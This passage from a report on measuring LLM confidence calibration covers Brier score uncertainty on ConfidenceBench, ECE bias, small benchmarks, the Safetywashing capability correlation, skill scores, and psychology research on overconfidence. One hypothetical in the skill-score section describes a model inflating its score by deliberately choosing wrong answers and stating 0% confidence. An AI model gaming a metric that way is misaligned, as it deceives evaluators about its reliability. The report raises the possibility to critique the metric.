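The Brier score is also an average over questions, so its standard error is the standard deviation of the individual losses divided by √n. ConfidenceBench doesn't publish the individual losses, but it is still possible to work out a maximum. Each loss lies between 0 and 1, so its square is never larger than the loss itself. If the mean loss is m, the mean of the squares is therefore at most m, and the variance is at most m − m². This gives:

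Standard error ≤ √(m(1 − m)/n)

Claude Opus 4.6 has a Brier score of 0.103, so its standard error is at most √(0.103 × 0.897/200), or about 0.021. The same limit holds when each question's loss is averaged over three runs, because that average also lies between 0 and 1.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, with a maximum standard error of 0.034. The standard error of the difference between the two models' scores can't exceed the sum of their standard errors, which is at most 0.056. The gap between the models is 0.264, more than four times that limit, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain it even under the least favourable assumptions.

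Five models scored worse than the blind-guessing baseline of 0.1875. On these assumptions, sampling error cannot explain the gap for two of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4, though Claude Sonnet 4 is a close case, with an interval from 0.191 to 0.311. The other three, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, may be worse than blind guessing or may have had an unlucky set of questions.

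GPT-5 Standard scored 0.117, only 0.014 behind Claude Opus 4.6. The standard error of that gap could be as high as 0.044, but only if every loss for both models is 0 or 1, and it could be far lower. The published figures therefore aren't enough to tell which model is better.

### Comparing models question by question

More precision is available because the models answered the same questions. Suppose one question is so misleading that both models get it wrong with high confidence. It raises both Brier scores, but it hardly affects the difference between them. A paired comparison makes use of this by taking the difference in loss on each question and computing the standard error of those differences. If both models' losses have standard deviation s, and the correlation between them is r, then:

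Standard error of the difference = s√(2(1 − r)/n)

If s = 0.2, for example, and the two models' losses were unrelated (r = 0), the standard error would be 0.020, and a gap of 0.014 could easily be luck. If both models had high losses on nearly the same questions (r = 0.9), the standard error would be 0.006, and the same gap would be more than twice that. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, a tester would need about 3,200 questions if r = 0 and 320 if r = 0.9.

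Accuracy works the same way, except that the only informative questions are those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got about 13 more questions right per run than Claude Opus 4.6. If there were 35 such questions and Gemini got 24 of them right, its lead would be unlikely to be luck, but if there were 61 and Gemini got 37 right, it could plausibly be luck. We don't know which case is closer to what happened, so we can't be certain that the model the paper's main claim calls "most accurate" is.

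ffrench-Constant and colleagues could release the loss on each numbered question without revealing the questions themselves, and anyone could then make these comparisons. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, though, so at the usual 95% standard about five pairs would seem to differ even if all the models were equally good. An analyst would need to choose a few comparisons in advance or set a stricter standard.

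Bowyer and colleagues also simulated paired comparisons of accuracy. On small tests, the standard paired intervals contained the true difference too rarely, and Bayesian intervals did better. The Bayesian method is for answers scored as right or wrong, so it would need adapting for Brier losses.

### Why ECE comes out too high

Accuracy and the Brier score are about as likely to be too high as too low. Expected calibration error, however, tends to be too high on a small test, and this bias is largest for the best-calibrated models.

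To see why, take one bin with nₖ answers from a perfectly calibrated model, all at confidence cₖ. Over many repetitions, the share of right answers would average cₖ. In any one test it will miss by some amount, with a standard error of √(cₖ(1 − cₖ)/nₖ). ECE ignores the sign of these misses, so they don't cancel. If the misses follow a bell curve, their average size is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard error. Averaging over the bins gives:

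Expected ECE ≈ 0.80 × Σₖ (nₖ/n) √(cₖ(1 − cₖ)/nₖ)

If 200 answers are spread evenly over ten bins, with confidence at the midpoints of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, the average of √(cₖ(1 − cₖ)) is 0.397. Dividing by √20, for the 20 answers in each bin, gives 0.089, and multiplying by 0.80 gives 0.07. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore have an expected ECE of about 0.07.

On four-option questions, stated confidence should rarely fall below 25%, but spreading the answers over only the top eight bins barely changes the result. Bunching changes it much more:

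| How a perfectly calibrated model's 200 answers fall | Expected ECE (arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| 20 in each of ten bins | 0.071 |
| 25 in each of the top eight bins | 0.068 |
| 100 at 95%, and 20 each at 45%, 55%, 65%, 75% and 85% | 0.049 |
| 150 at 95% and 50 at 25% | 0.023 |
| All 200 at 95% | 0.012 |

Bunching lowers the figure for two reasons. Fuller bins give steadier percentages, and answers near 100% confidence leave less room for luck.

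In ConfidenceBench, the lowest ECEs are 0.067 for GPT-5 Standard and 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6. We would expect a perfectly calibrated model to score about the same if its answers were spread evenly across the confidence bins. A single run of such a model could easily score anywhere from 0.04 to 0.10, and eight of the 15 models are in that range. But if a model bunched its answers near 95%, an ECE of 0.07 would indicate real miscalibration. A reader needs the number of answers in each bin to tell these cases apart. Averaging the three runs doesn't help, because having only 200 questions inflates the ECE of every run.

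The calibration gap avoids this bias because it keeps the sign of each error. Claude Opus 4.6's underconfidence in all four categories is probably better evidence of miscalibration than its ECE. Each category has only 50 questions, though, so the standard error of each gap could be as much as 0.07 even for a perfectly calibrated model.

The method used to estimate calibration error can also change how far apart two models score. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report a version that replaces the bins with a smooth curve. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.059 on it and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores 0.115, a difference of 0.056. The difference was 0.017 with bins.

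### Better estimates of calibration error

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias by simulation. They fitted curves to the confidence and accuracy of real image classifiers to create artificial models with a known calibration error. They then compared the error estimated from samples of these models' answers with the true error. In one test, they drew a million samples of 200 answers each from a perfectly calibrated model. The usual estimate, with 15 bins of equal width, was consistently and substantially above the true value of zero.

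Roelofs and colleagues also asked how large a calibration error must be for a test to detect it, if the test may falsely flag only 5% of perfectly calibrated models. With fewer than 500 answers, the test reliably detected only errors of more than 10 percentage points. Detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 answers. These thresholds don't transfer exactly to ConfidenceBench, because they square the distances before averaging and take the square root at the end, which gives large errors more weight. The thresholds still suggest that 200 questions can reveal gross miscalibration but not small differences.

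They propose using bins that hold equal numbers of answers instead of bins of equal width, which reduced the bias in all their comparisons. They also propose using the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. Using the resulting estimate, they picked the best of three ways to correct a model's confidence for seven of ten models, compared with three of ten using the usual estimate. Ten models are too few to show how large the advantage is, but its direction is consistent with their simulations.

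*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) addresses the cause more directly. Ordinary ECE uses the same answers to estimate the accuracy in each bin and to measure how far confidence is from it, so chance fluctuations count as miscalibration. V-ECE separates these steps by splitting the answers into five parts, fitting a correction to the model's confidence on four of them, and testing that correction on the fifth. It repeats this until each part has been used once for testing.

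For errors measured as plain distances, only the direction of the correction matters. Suppose a model states 90%, but its accuracy at that level, estimated from the other four parts, is lower. Each held-out answer at 90% then adds 0.9 to the total if it is wrong and subtracts 0.1 if it is right. If the true accuracy is 80%, the expected contribution is 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.10, which equals the true distance. If the correction pointed the wrong way, the expected contribution would be −0.10. A poor correction can therefore lower the expected result but never raise it above the true error.

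Berta and colleagues tested this on 176 two-class classifiers with artificial outcomes, so they knew the true calibration error. Most methods that used the same answers twice overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, while the versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. Overestimating less often didn't always make V-ECE more accurate. For plain distances, its standard version was statistically tied with ordinary ECE using bins that held equal numbers of answers, and methods that reused the answers ranked models more accurately.

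The smallest dataset in the test had 915 answers. With 200, each held-out part would have only 40, and it is unclear how well the method would work. An analyst who applied it to ConfidenceBench would also have to keep all three answers to a question in the same part. Otherwise, the correction could be fitted and tested on answers to the same question.

### The Metacognitive Probe

Some confidence tests are much smaller than ConfidenceBench. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) tested eight models on 78 questions in five tasks. It has 15 slots, but ten are exact retests of the five tasks. Some of the models gave identical output every time, which Oliveira presents as evidence that the code is stable. Like the three runs of ConfidenceBench, these retests do not show how the models would do on different questions.

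The main finding is that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the eight models on one task and lowest on another. It scored 88 out of 100 on a task with 24 questions, such as how many subway stations New York has, where its confidence was a fairly good guide to which answers were right. On a task with 12 factual questions, it scored 41. It stated 100% confidence in eleven of those answers and 95% in the other, but the automatic marking counted only eight as correct.

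Oliveira then checked the 12 answers one by one and found that two of the four "errors" were correct answers marked wrong. The model named the right three winners of the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics, but it wrote "Robert B. Laughlin" where the answer key had no middle initial. It also named NATO's first Secretary-General as Lord Ismay, while the key had Hastings Ismay.

The task has only 12 questions, so two marking errors change the score a lot. The score is 100 × (1 − Brier score), minus penalties for confidence that hardly varies. By Oliveira's formula, Gemini 2.5 Flash should have about 67 points before penalties, although the paper reports 60. Marking the two answers as right raises the 67 to about 83. The penalties depend only on the spread of confidence, so they don't change, and the final score rises from 41 to about 58. This reduces the gap between the two tasks from 47 points to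 about 30.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on this task, with 88, but Oliveira has not yet published the same check of its answers, so a fair comparison isn't possible. The size of the penalties is also questionable, because Oliveira set their thresholds after seeing the results. Across nine plausible settings, and with the original marking, the gap ranged from 30 to 56 points.

Gemini 2.5 Flash stated 100% confidence in two answers that were wrong according to the answer key. A system that asked for human review only when confidence fell below 80% would have missed both. This shows that such errors can happen even though the sample is small, but two cases are too few to estimate how often.

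Twelve or 24 questions are not enough to rank the models. On the 24-question task, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the strongest rank correlation between confidence and correctness, at 0.55, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.80. GLM-5 had the weakest, but its interval, from −0.34 to 0.54, overlaps Gemini's. Eight models are also too few to show whether the overall score differs from general ability. The score's correlation with MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, was 0.64, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.93. Oliveira accepts most of these limits and calls the whole instrument exploratory.

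### The bird-taxonomy benchmark

DanRKAlex (2026), in *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, asked six models 54 questions each about the sizes of bird groups. For each genus, family or order (a genus is part of a family, which is part of an order), the model gave a low, a middle and a high estimate. The low estimate should have a 10% chance of being above the true number, and the high one a 90% chance. Bird classifications change often, so a model should have some knowledge of them but also some uncertainty.

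GPT-4o had the best ECE of the six. Its confidence was flat, and its accuracy happened to be flat at about the same level, so it behaved much like the constant forecaster. DanRKAlex noticed this by looking at more than ECE, and concluded that ECE had misranked GPT-4o. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (2026) also warns that relying on ECE alone is misleading. Varied confidence figures don't guarantee good calibration either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used more distinct values than Claude Sonnet 5 but had worse calibration.

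The questions also made it possible to check whether a model's answers were consistent. A genus can't be larger than the family it belongs to, so answers that imply otherwise contradict each other, whatever the true numbers are. DanRKAlex asked about each group in a separate session so that the models couldn't refer back to their earlier answers. There were only two strict contradictions, both from Claude Haiku 4.5. In the logs of their reasoning, Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also sometimes treated a genus and its family as the same size, a subtler fault that an average score would not have shown.

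It is less clear that the estimates measure what they should. In *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know*, another post about the same benchmark, DanRKAlex doubts whether the models understand what 10% and 90% estimates are. All the models put the three numbers in the right order, but they might have answered quite differently if the prompt had asked for a standard deviation.

The benchmark is also too small to rank the strongest models. DanRKAlex estimates that it would take about 1,000 questions to separate Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Claude Opus 4.8, and more than 3,000 to separate Claude Sonnet 5 from Opus 4.8. The second post still reports that Sonnet 5 led on answers that were both consistent and right, with 22 out of 28 against 19 for Opus. Even a paired comparison could not make that lead strong evidence that Sonnet 5 is better. At best, the models differed on only three cases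 and Sonnet 5 won all three, but two equally good models would produce a 3–0 split in one direction or the other a quarter of the time.

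## The Safetywashing study: is a calibration score an accuracy score under another name?

Adding questions makes a confidence score more precise but doesn't ensure that it measures the right thing. If stronger models get better confidence scores only because they answer more questions correctly, the test adds little to an accuracy benchmark. In 2024, Ren and colleagues looked for this overlap across AI safety benchmarks. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

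### How the study measured the overlap

Ren and colleagues collected scores on their twelve capability benchmarks for 27 base models, which had only learned to continue text, and 26 chat models, which had further training to follow instructions. They rescaled each benchmark to the same mean and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. For the chat models, this sum accounted for 71% of the variation in scores. They used each model's value for this sum as its capabilities score. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

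Safetywashing then correlated the capabilities score with each safety benchmark using Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the models. It ranges from −100%, when the two orders are opposite, to 100%, when they are the same. The study arranged all the safety scores so that higher meant safer, and treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

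TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had an 81% correlation with general capability, so a developer could probably have improved its score just by training a more capable model. A test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) had a correlation of −67%, so more capable models tended to do worse. Ren and colleagues mention the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of thinking two things differ because they have different names.

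For calibration, "Safetywashing" made a simpler comparison, between a model's calibration score and its accuracy on the same data. The language models answered MMLU, and 44 vision models classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The two calibration scores were the Brier score and root mean squared (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy.

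| Correlation with accuracy | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models, MMLU | 95.5% | 20.1% |
| Base models, MMLU | 98.6% | 2.5% |
| Vision models, ImageNet | 98.5% | 15.2% |

The results changed little with other question sets. Ren and colleagues concluded that comparing different models' calibration by Brier score is highly misleading, and recommended RMS calibration error instead.

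### Why the Brier score follows accuracy

Their explanation rests on the split of the Brier score into calibration and refinement. RMS calibration error is the square root of the calibration term, so it leaves out refinement, and refinement is small when a model is very accurate. Splitting refinement once more makes the role of accuracy plainer. If a is the model's overall accuracy and aₖ its accuracy in group k, then:

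Σₖ (nₖ/n) aₖ(1 − aₖ) = a(1 − a) − Σₖ (nₖ/n)(aₖ − a)²

The first term on the right, a(1 − a), depends on accuracy alone, and statisticians call it uncertainty. The sum subtracted from it is resolution, which grows as the model's confidence separates likely successes from likely failures. Therefore:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + a(1 − a)

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) uses this version and warns that the uncertainty term is comparable only within one model and one dataset. Between models, it can outweigh the other terms. When accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, the uncertainty term, a(1 − a), falls by 0.15, from 0.24 to 0.09. A model whose confidence is 20 points too high on every question has a calibration term of only 0.04. Ren and colleagues compared very weak models with strong ones, so their accuracies must have differed a lot.

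There is a complication, because the Brier score in their study is not quite the one they split. It averages the squared errors over all the answer options, while ConfidenceBench scores only the confidence in the chosen answer. Take a constant forecaster on four-option questions that gives its chosen answer a probability equal to its accuracy and divides the rest evenly among the other three. If those three are equally likely to be right when it is wrong, it scores as follows (by arithmetic):

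| Accuracy | Brier score, chosen answer only | Brier score, all four options |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.120 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.047 |

The version with all four options improves at every step, but the version with only the chosen answer gets worse at first. Some of the 95.5% may therefore be due to which version Ren and colleagues used, so we can't assume the figure applies to ConfidenceBench.

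### Evidence from newer models

The study tested language models from 2024 or earlier. No one seems to have repeated the whole analysis on models from 2025 and 2026, but several papers test parts of it, mostly the more surprising half of the result, that calibration error hardly depends on accuracy.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) partly supports it. In the settings where its theory predicts good calibration, it found no correlation between models' accuracy and a smoothed version of ECE. In settings where models were overconfident, it found little correlation beyond what a ceiling on the error would produce. Overconfidence produces the largest error, 1 − a, when a model with accuracy a claims 100% confidence every time, so the ceiling falls as accuracy rises.

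*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger link. It compared small models with large ones, and models with and without extended reasoning, on five question sets. The larger a model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other model's, with a correlation of −0.67 over 40 comparisons. A simple case shows why. If an overconfident model states the same confidence q on every question, its ECE is q − a, where a is its accuracy. So if two models claim 100% confidence every time, the more accurate one gets a lower ECE, although their confidence is equally uninformative.

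*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports the same pattern within individual reasoning models, apparently across question sets. A model's ECE was higher where its accuracy was lower, with correlations from −0.69 for Claude to −1 for Gemini. The paper attributes this to overconfidence. That probably reconciles the findings, because calibration error can be independent of accuracy among roughly calibrated models, but not among models that all state high confidence regardless of their accuracy. Ren and colleagues used the probabilities that models assign to the answer options, whereas most confidence benchmarks use stated confidence, which is often too high.

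KalshiBench is a weaker counterexample than it seems. Its five models were about equally accurate but had very different ECEs, and a confusing instruction probably caused much of that spread. According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?*, the prompt asked for a yes-or-no prediction and then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes", so a firm "no" should come with a low number. GPT-5.2's published scores imply that it answered "no" about 230 times out of 300, but it gave a number below 50% only once. It almost certainly reported confidence in its own answers, so the scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes".

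If so, the model's overconfidence was about 15 points (80% confidence with 65% accuracy), and the reported ECE of 0.395 is far too high. The finding that extra reasoning made its calibration worse is then also unreliable.

Some recent models have improved in ways that accuracy alone can't explain. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports a best Brier score of 0.098 among the models it tested in June 2026. In July, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.070 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.073. Higher accuracy could have produced that drop, but the paper also reports two other things that affect the Brier score. The first is how closely a model's mean confidence matches its accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol's was within 0.1 points, whereas most of the June models were overconfident, one by 29 points. The second is whether a model's more confident answers are more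 likely to be right, and the best result on that measure rose from 7.8 points to 12.4.

### Can researchers remove accuracy from the comparison?

Yang and colleagues propose three ways to compare two models as if they were equally accurate. One uses only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Another keeps all the answers but reweights them until the two accuracies match. In the third, both models rate the same pool of answers, including each other's. The model with the better ordinary ECE lost its lead under at least one of these methods in 72% of 120 comparisons.

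That shows how fragile the ordinary rankings are, but the new rankings aren't necessarily fairer. Suppose two models are perfectly calibrated, one with 90% confidence and 90% accuracy, the other with 70% for both. To bring the stronger model down to 70% accuracy, the weighting method gives each of its wrong answers a weight of 3 and each right answer a weight of 7/9. Its confidence stays at 90%, so the method penalises it with a rise in ECE from 0 to 0.20, even though that confidence matched its actual accuracy. The weaker model's ECE stays at 0.

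Yang and colleagues recommend the weighting method as the default and use the shared pool mainly as a diagnostic. The shared pool is arguably fairer, because both models estimate the probability of the same events. But it tests something slightly different, because judging another model's answer differs from judging one's own. The experiments also cover only open models, so they don't show how often rankings would reverse among the commercial models in ConfidenceBench.

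### Applying the test to ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues state that accuracy and calibration "diverge substantially" across model families. Their own results table shows a close relationship. The correlations here are recomputed from that table and don't appear in the paper. Across the 15 models, the Brier score and accuracy correlate at about −0.90. (The sign is negative because lower Brier scores are better. Ranking the models with higher as better, as Ren and colleagues did, gives 91%.) ECE and accuracy correlate at about −0.79, or −0.71 without Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is extreme on both.

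The formula for the Brier score explains only some of this. If each of the 15 models had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, their scores would run from 0.143 to 0.247. The real scores run from 0.103 to 0.367, a range more than twice as wide. So in this sample, the more accurate models also tended to give better confidence estimates, or at least to be less overconfident.

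The paper offers two pieces of evidence that calibration and accuracy diverge. One is the contrast between its two leading models, which is weak evidence because their Brier scores are tied. The other is that five models failed to beat the blind-guessing baseline of 0.1875, but that baseline is a poor standard for a model that answers better than chance.

A blind guesser has an advantage under the Brier score because it can be fairly sure that any given answer is wrong. A constant forecaster, which states the same confidence every time, scores a(1 − a) if it is perfectly calibrated, where a is its accuracy. That score is above the paper's baseline of 0.1875 whenever accuracy is between 25% and 75%. Claude Opus 4.1 was right 67.3% of the time, so a constant forecaster with its accuracy would score 0.673 × 0.327 = 0.220. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.191, which narrowly fails the baseline, but its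 confidence is clearly more useful than a single well-chosen number.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also fails the baseline but beats its own constant forecaster, scoring 0.227 against 0.239. Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly ties with its own, scoring 0.213 against 0.212. Of the five models, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite do worse than a constant forecaster by more than rounding could explain, and Claude Sonnet 4 does so by just 0.007.

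The baseline is too easy for accurate models to beat. A model that reports 100% confidence on every question has a Brier score of 1 − a, where a is its accuracy, so it passes if its accuracy is above 81.25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with 82.7% accuracy, would have passed with a score of 0.173 even if it had reported 100% confidence every time.

### A baseline for each model

A fairer baseline compares each model with a constant forecaster of the same accuracy. Weather forecasters have the same problem with places where it nearly always rains. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a rain forest, where a lazy daily forecast of 95% gets a good Brier score, and recommends a skill score that measures improvement over the lazy forecast. For a model's confidence in its own answers, the skill score is:

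Skill = 1 − Brier score / (a(1 − a))

The skill score is 0 for a model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, and 1 for a model that gives 100% when right and 0% when wrong. By the three-part split above, the score equals resolution minus the calibration term, all divided by a(1 − a). It is therefore positive when separating right answers from wrong ones raises the score more than miscalibration lowers it.

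The table gives the recomputed skill scores for ConfidenceBench.

| | Brier score | Constant forecaster with the same accuracy | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tester | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 0.201 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.32 |
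| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 0.244 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.48 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview drops from joint first to seventh of the 15 models. Its Brier score equals Claude Opus 4.6's, but more of it comes from accuracy. The skill score therefore supports the paper's claim about these two models better than the Brier score the paper relies on does. The human tester moves into first place and would stay there, with a score of 0.53, if the true accuracy were the 66% that the category figures imply. With 200 questions and a single volunteer, neither change is certain,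 and the models from GPT-5 Nano to Claude Sonnet 4.6 are too close to rank.

Moving GPT-5 from low to standard reasoning effort raised its skill score from 0.25 to 0.35, so the improvement in its Brier score didn't come only from extra right answers.

The skill score also has weaknesses. If GPT-5 Nano's 112 refusals are counted as random guesses with 25% confidence, its accuracy falls but its skill rises from 0.36 to about 0.39, because guesses labelled 25% that are right a quarter of the time count as excellent self-knowledge. A model could also inflate its score by deliberately choosing wrong options on half the questions and stating 0% confidence in those answers. There is no sign that any model did this, but the possibility is a good reason not to make the skill score a target for developers.

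Even the skill score correlates with accuracy, at about 0.79 across the 15 models, or 0.70 without Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Some of this may again be due to overconfidence, since a model that always states 95% does less badly on the skill score as its accuracy approaches 95%. But more capable models may also be better at estimating when they will be wrong.

### How much a correlation can settle

A high correlation with accuracy doesn't prove that a confidence test measures only accuracy. If self-knowledge improves with general ability, even a perfect test of self-knowledge would correlate with accuracy. Ren and colleagues allow for this, and argue that if a benchmark measures a safety property and also tracks capability, the property will probably improve as models become more capable. They conclude that researchers should work on problems that greater capability won't solve. That is a reason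 to set research priorities differently, but a hospital choosing a model today still needs to know how reliable the model's confidence is.

The exceptions to the overall trend may matter most for that choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered about 69% of the ConfidenceBench questions correctly, but their skill scores were 0.32 and 0.00. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either, even though Gemini's confidence figures, used without adjustment, were no better than a constant and Claude's were useful. Two models can differ this much even when the correlation across 15 models is −0.90.

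The Brier score is also still sound for comparing different methods on one model, as Ren and colleagues note. If the answers stay the same, a(1 − a) is the same for every method, so any difference in the Brier score must come from calibration or resolution. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* compares a model's stated confidence with a probe, a small program that estimates confidence from the model's internal activity. The probe had almost no calibration error and separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. Both methods judged the same answers, so the models' accuracy can't explain the probe's better results.

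The correlations may also rest on fewer than 15 independent cases. ConfidenceBench tested 15 models, but they come from three companies, and three of them are GPT-5 at different levels of effort. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a small group of models can be. Among the first seven models tested, those that did better on one agent-safety benchmark tended to do worse on another, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02, and leaving out a single developer could move it as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39.

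The ConfidenceBench correlations hold up better under the same check. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are left out in turn, the correlation with accuracy stays between −0.89 and −0.92 for the Brier score and between −0.76 and −0.87 for ECE. But these are only three companies, and a model from a fourth might not fit the pattern.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A score produced by rolling dice would have almost no correlation. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found no clear link between three safety scores and success at ordinary tasks. They don't treat this as proof that the tests measure something separate, because with about 19 models they could reliably detect only correlations of around 0.62 or more.

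RMS calibration error has a similar limitation when it replaces the Brier score. It leaves out refinement, and therefore resolution, so a forecaster that always gives the same probability can get a perfect result.

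## Trivia questions in psychology: how the choice of questions can create overconfidence

A calibration score describes a model's answers to a chosen set of questions. Psychologists who study human confidence have argued since the early 1990s about how much the choice of questions matters. Most of their evidence comes from trivia quizzes in a format close to ConfidenceBench's.

### The classic experiments

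In the standard task, a participant reads a question with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. The participant picks one and states the probability that it is right, from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certainty). The researcher then compares each confidence level with the percentage of answers at that level that were right.

In 1977, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that when people were completely sure of an answer, they were right only 70% to 85% of the time, according to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. People can be sure of a wrong answer because they mix up similar words. Many, for example, confuse absinthe, a liqueur, with amethyst. In case the participants had misunderstood probabilities, the team ran a second experiment that asked for odds instead, with questions about causes of death such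 as leukemia and drowning.

*Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) describes a review by Fischhoff of attempts to reduce overconfidence with rewards, warnings, clearer instructions and better answer formats. None of the attempts had much effect.

Also in 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported that overconfidence depends on difficulty. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) reported that people were overconfident on questions where their accuracy was below about 75% and underconfident on easier ones. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect, and researchers have since looked for it in language models, using LifeEval and five other question sets.

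Many psychologists blamed overconfidence on faulty thinking. One popular theory was that people choose an answer and then search their memory mainly for evidence that supports it.

### Cues that usually work

Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed that people's confidence is mostly sound and that the choice of questions makes them look overconfident. Their theory covers quick answers to questions such as "Which city has more inhabitants, Heidelberg or Bonn?"

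Someone who remembers both cities' populations can answer directly and will state 100% confidence. Usually people don't remember, so they look for a cue, a fact that tends to go with the answer. One cue for the size of a German city was whether it had a football team in the Bundesliga, the top national league. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, when only one city in a pair had a team, that city was larger 91% of the time.

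The person tries cues in order of reliability, starting with the most reliable, until one separates the two cities. The football cue doesn't separate Heidelberg from Bonn, for example, because neither had a Bundesliga team. The first cue that separates the cities determines both the answer and the confidence. Someone who relies on the football cue picks the city with the team and states about 91%, because experience has taught them roughly how often the cue is right. If no cue helps, they guess and state 50%.

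This method gives good calibration if the questions are a fair sample of the cities. But quiz writers look for difficult or surprising questions. "Which is farther north, New York or Rome?" makes a good quiz question because almost everyone wrongly picks New York. Quiz writers rarely ask about Berlin and Rome, where the usual cue gives the right answer. A quiz therefore contains too many questions on which a normally reliable cue fails, and people who are as confident as the cue usually warrants will be overconfident.

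A short formula, which is not in the paper, shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a cue is right in a share v of ordinary cases, and the quiz writer is k times as likely to include a case where it fails as one where it works. Then:

Accuracy on the quiz = v / (v + k(1 − v))

For the football cue, v is 0.91, and the person states 91% every time.

| How likely the writer is to include a case where the cue fails | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
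|---|---|---|
| Half as likely as a case where it works | 95% | −4 points |
| Equally likely | 91% | 0 |
| 3 times as likely | 77% | +14 points |
| 5 times as likely | 67% | +24 points |
| 10 times as likely | 50% | +41 points |

The person has the same knowledge and the same confidence in every row. Only the writer's taste in questions differs.

### Random cities and selected trivia

To test the theory, Gigerenzer and colleagues needed questions that nobody had picked for being interesting. They listed all 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, drew 25 at random, and asked about all 300 possible pairs. They also took 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz answered both sets. A second experiment used 97 new students and all 210 pairs from a new random draw of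 21 cities.

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, selected trivia | 52.9% | 66.7% | +13.8 points |
| Experiment 1, random cities | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 points |
| Experiment 2, selected trivia | 56.2% | 71.6% | +15.4 points |
| Experiment 2, random cities | 75.3% | 78.1% | +2.8 points |

The same people were clearly overconfident on the trivia and, on average, close to calibrated on the cities. Changing the questions had far more effect than warning people about overconfidence. In the first experiment, the researchers warned half of the students, and the warning made no difference to their confidence.

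The average gap on the random cities was small because errors in opposite directions largely offset each other. The students were underconfident when they stated low confidence and overconfident when they stated high confidence. When they were certain, they were right 90.8% of the time, compared with 72.4% on the trivia.

The 300 pairs also provide less information than 300 separate questions would, because they involve only 25 cities. A single city with a surprising population affects 24 pairs. The second draw of cities is therefore a useful check, and it gave nearly the same result.

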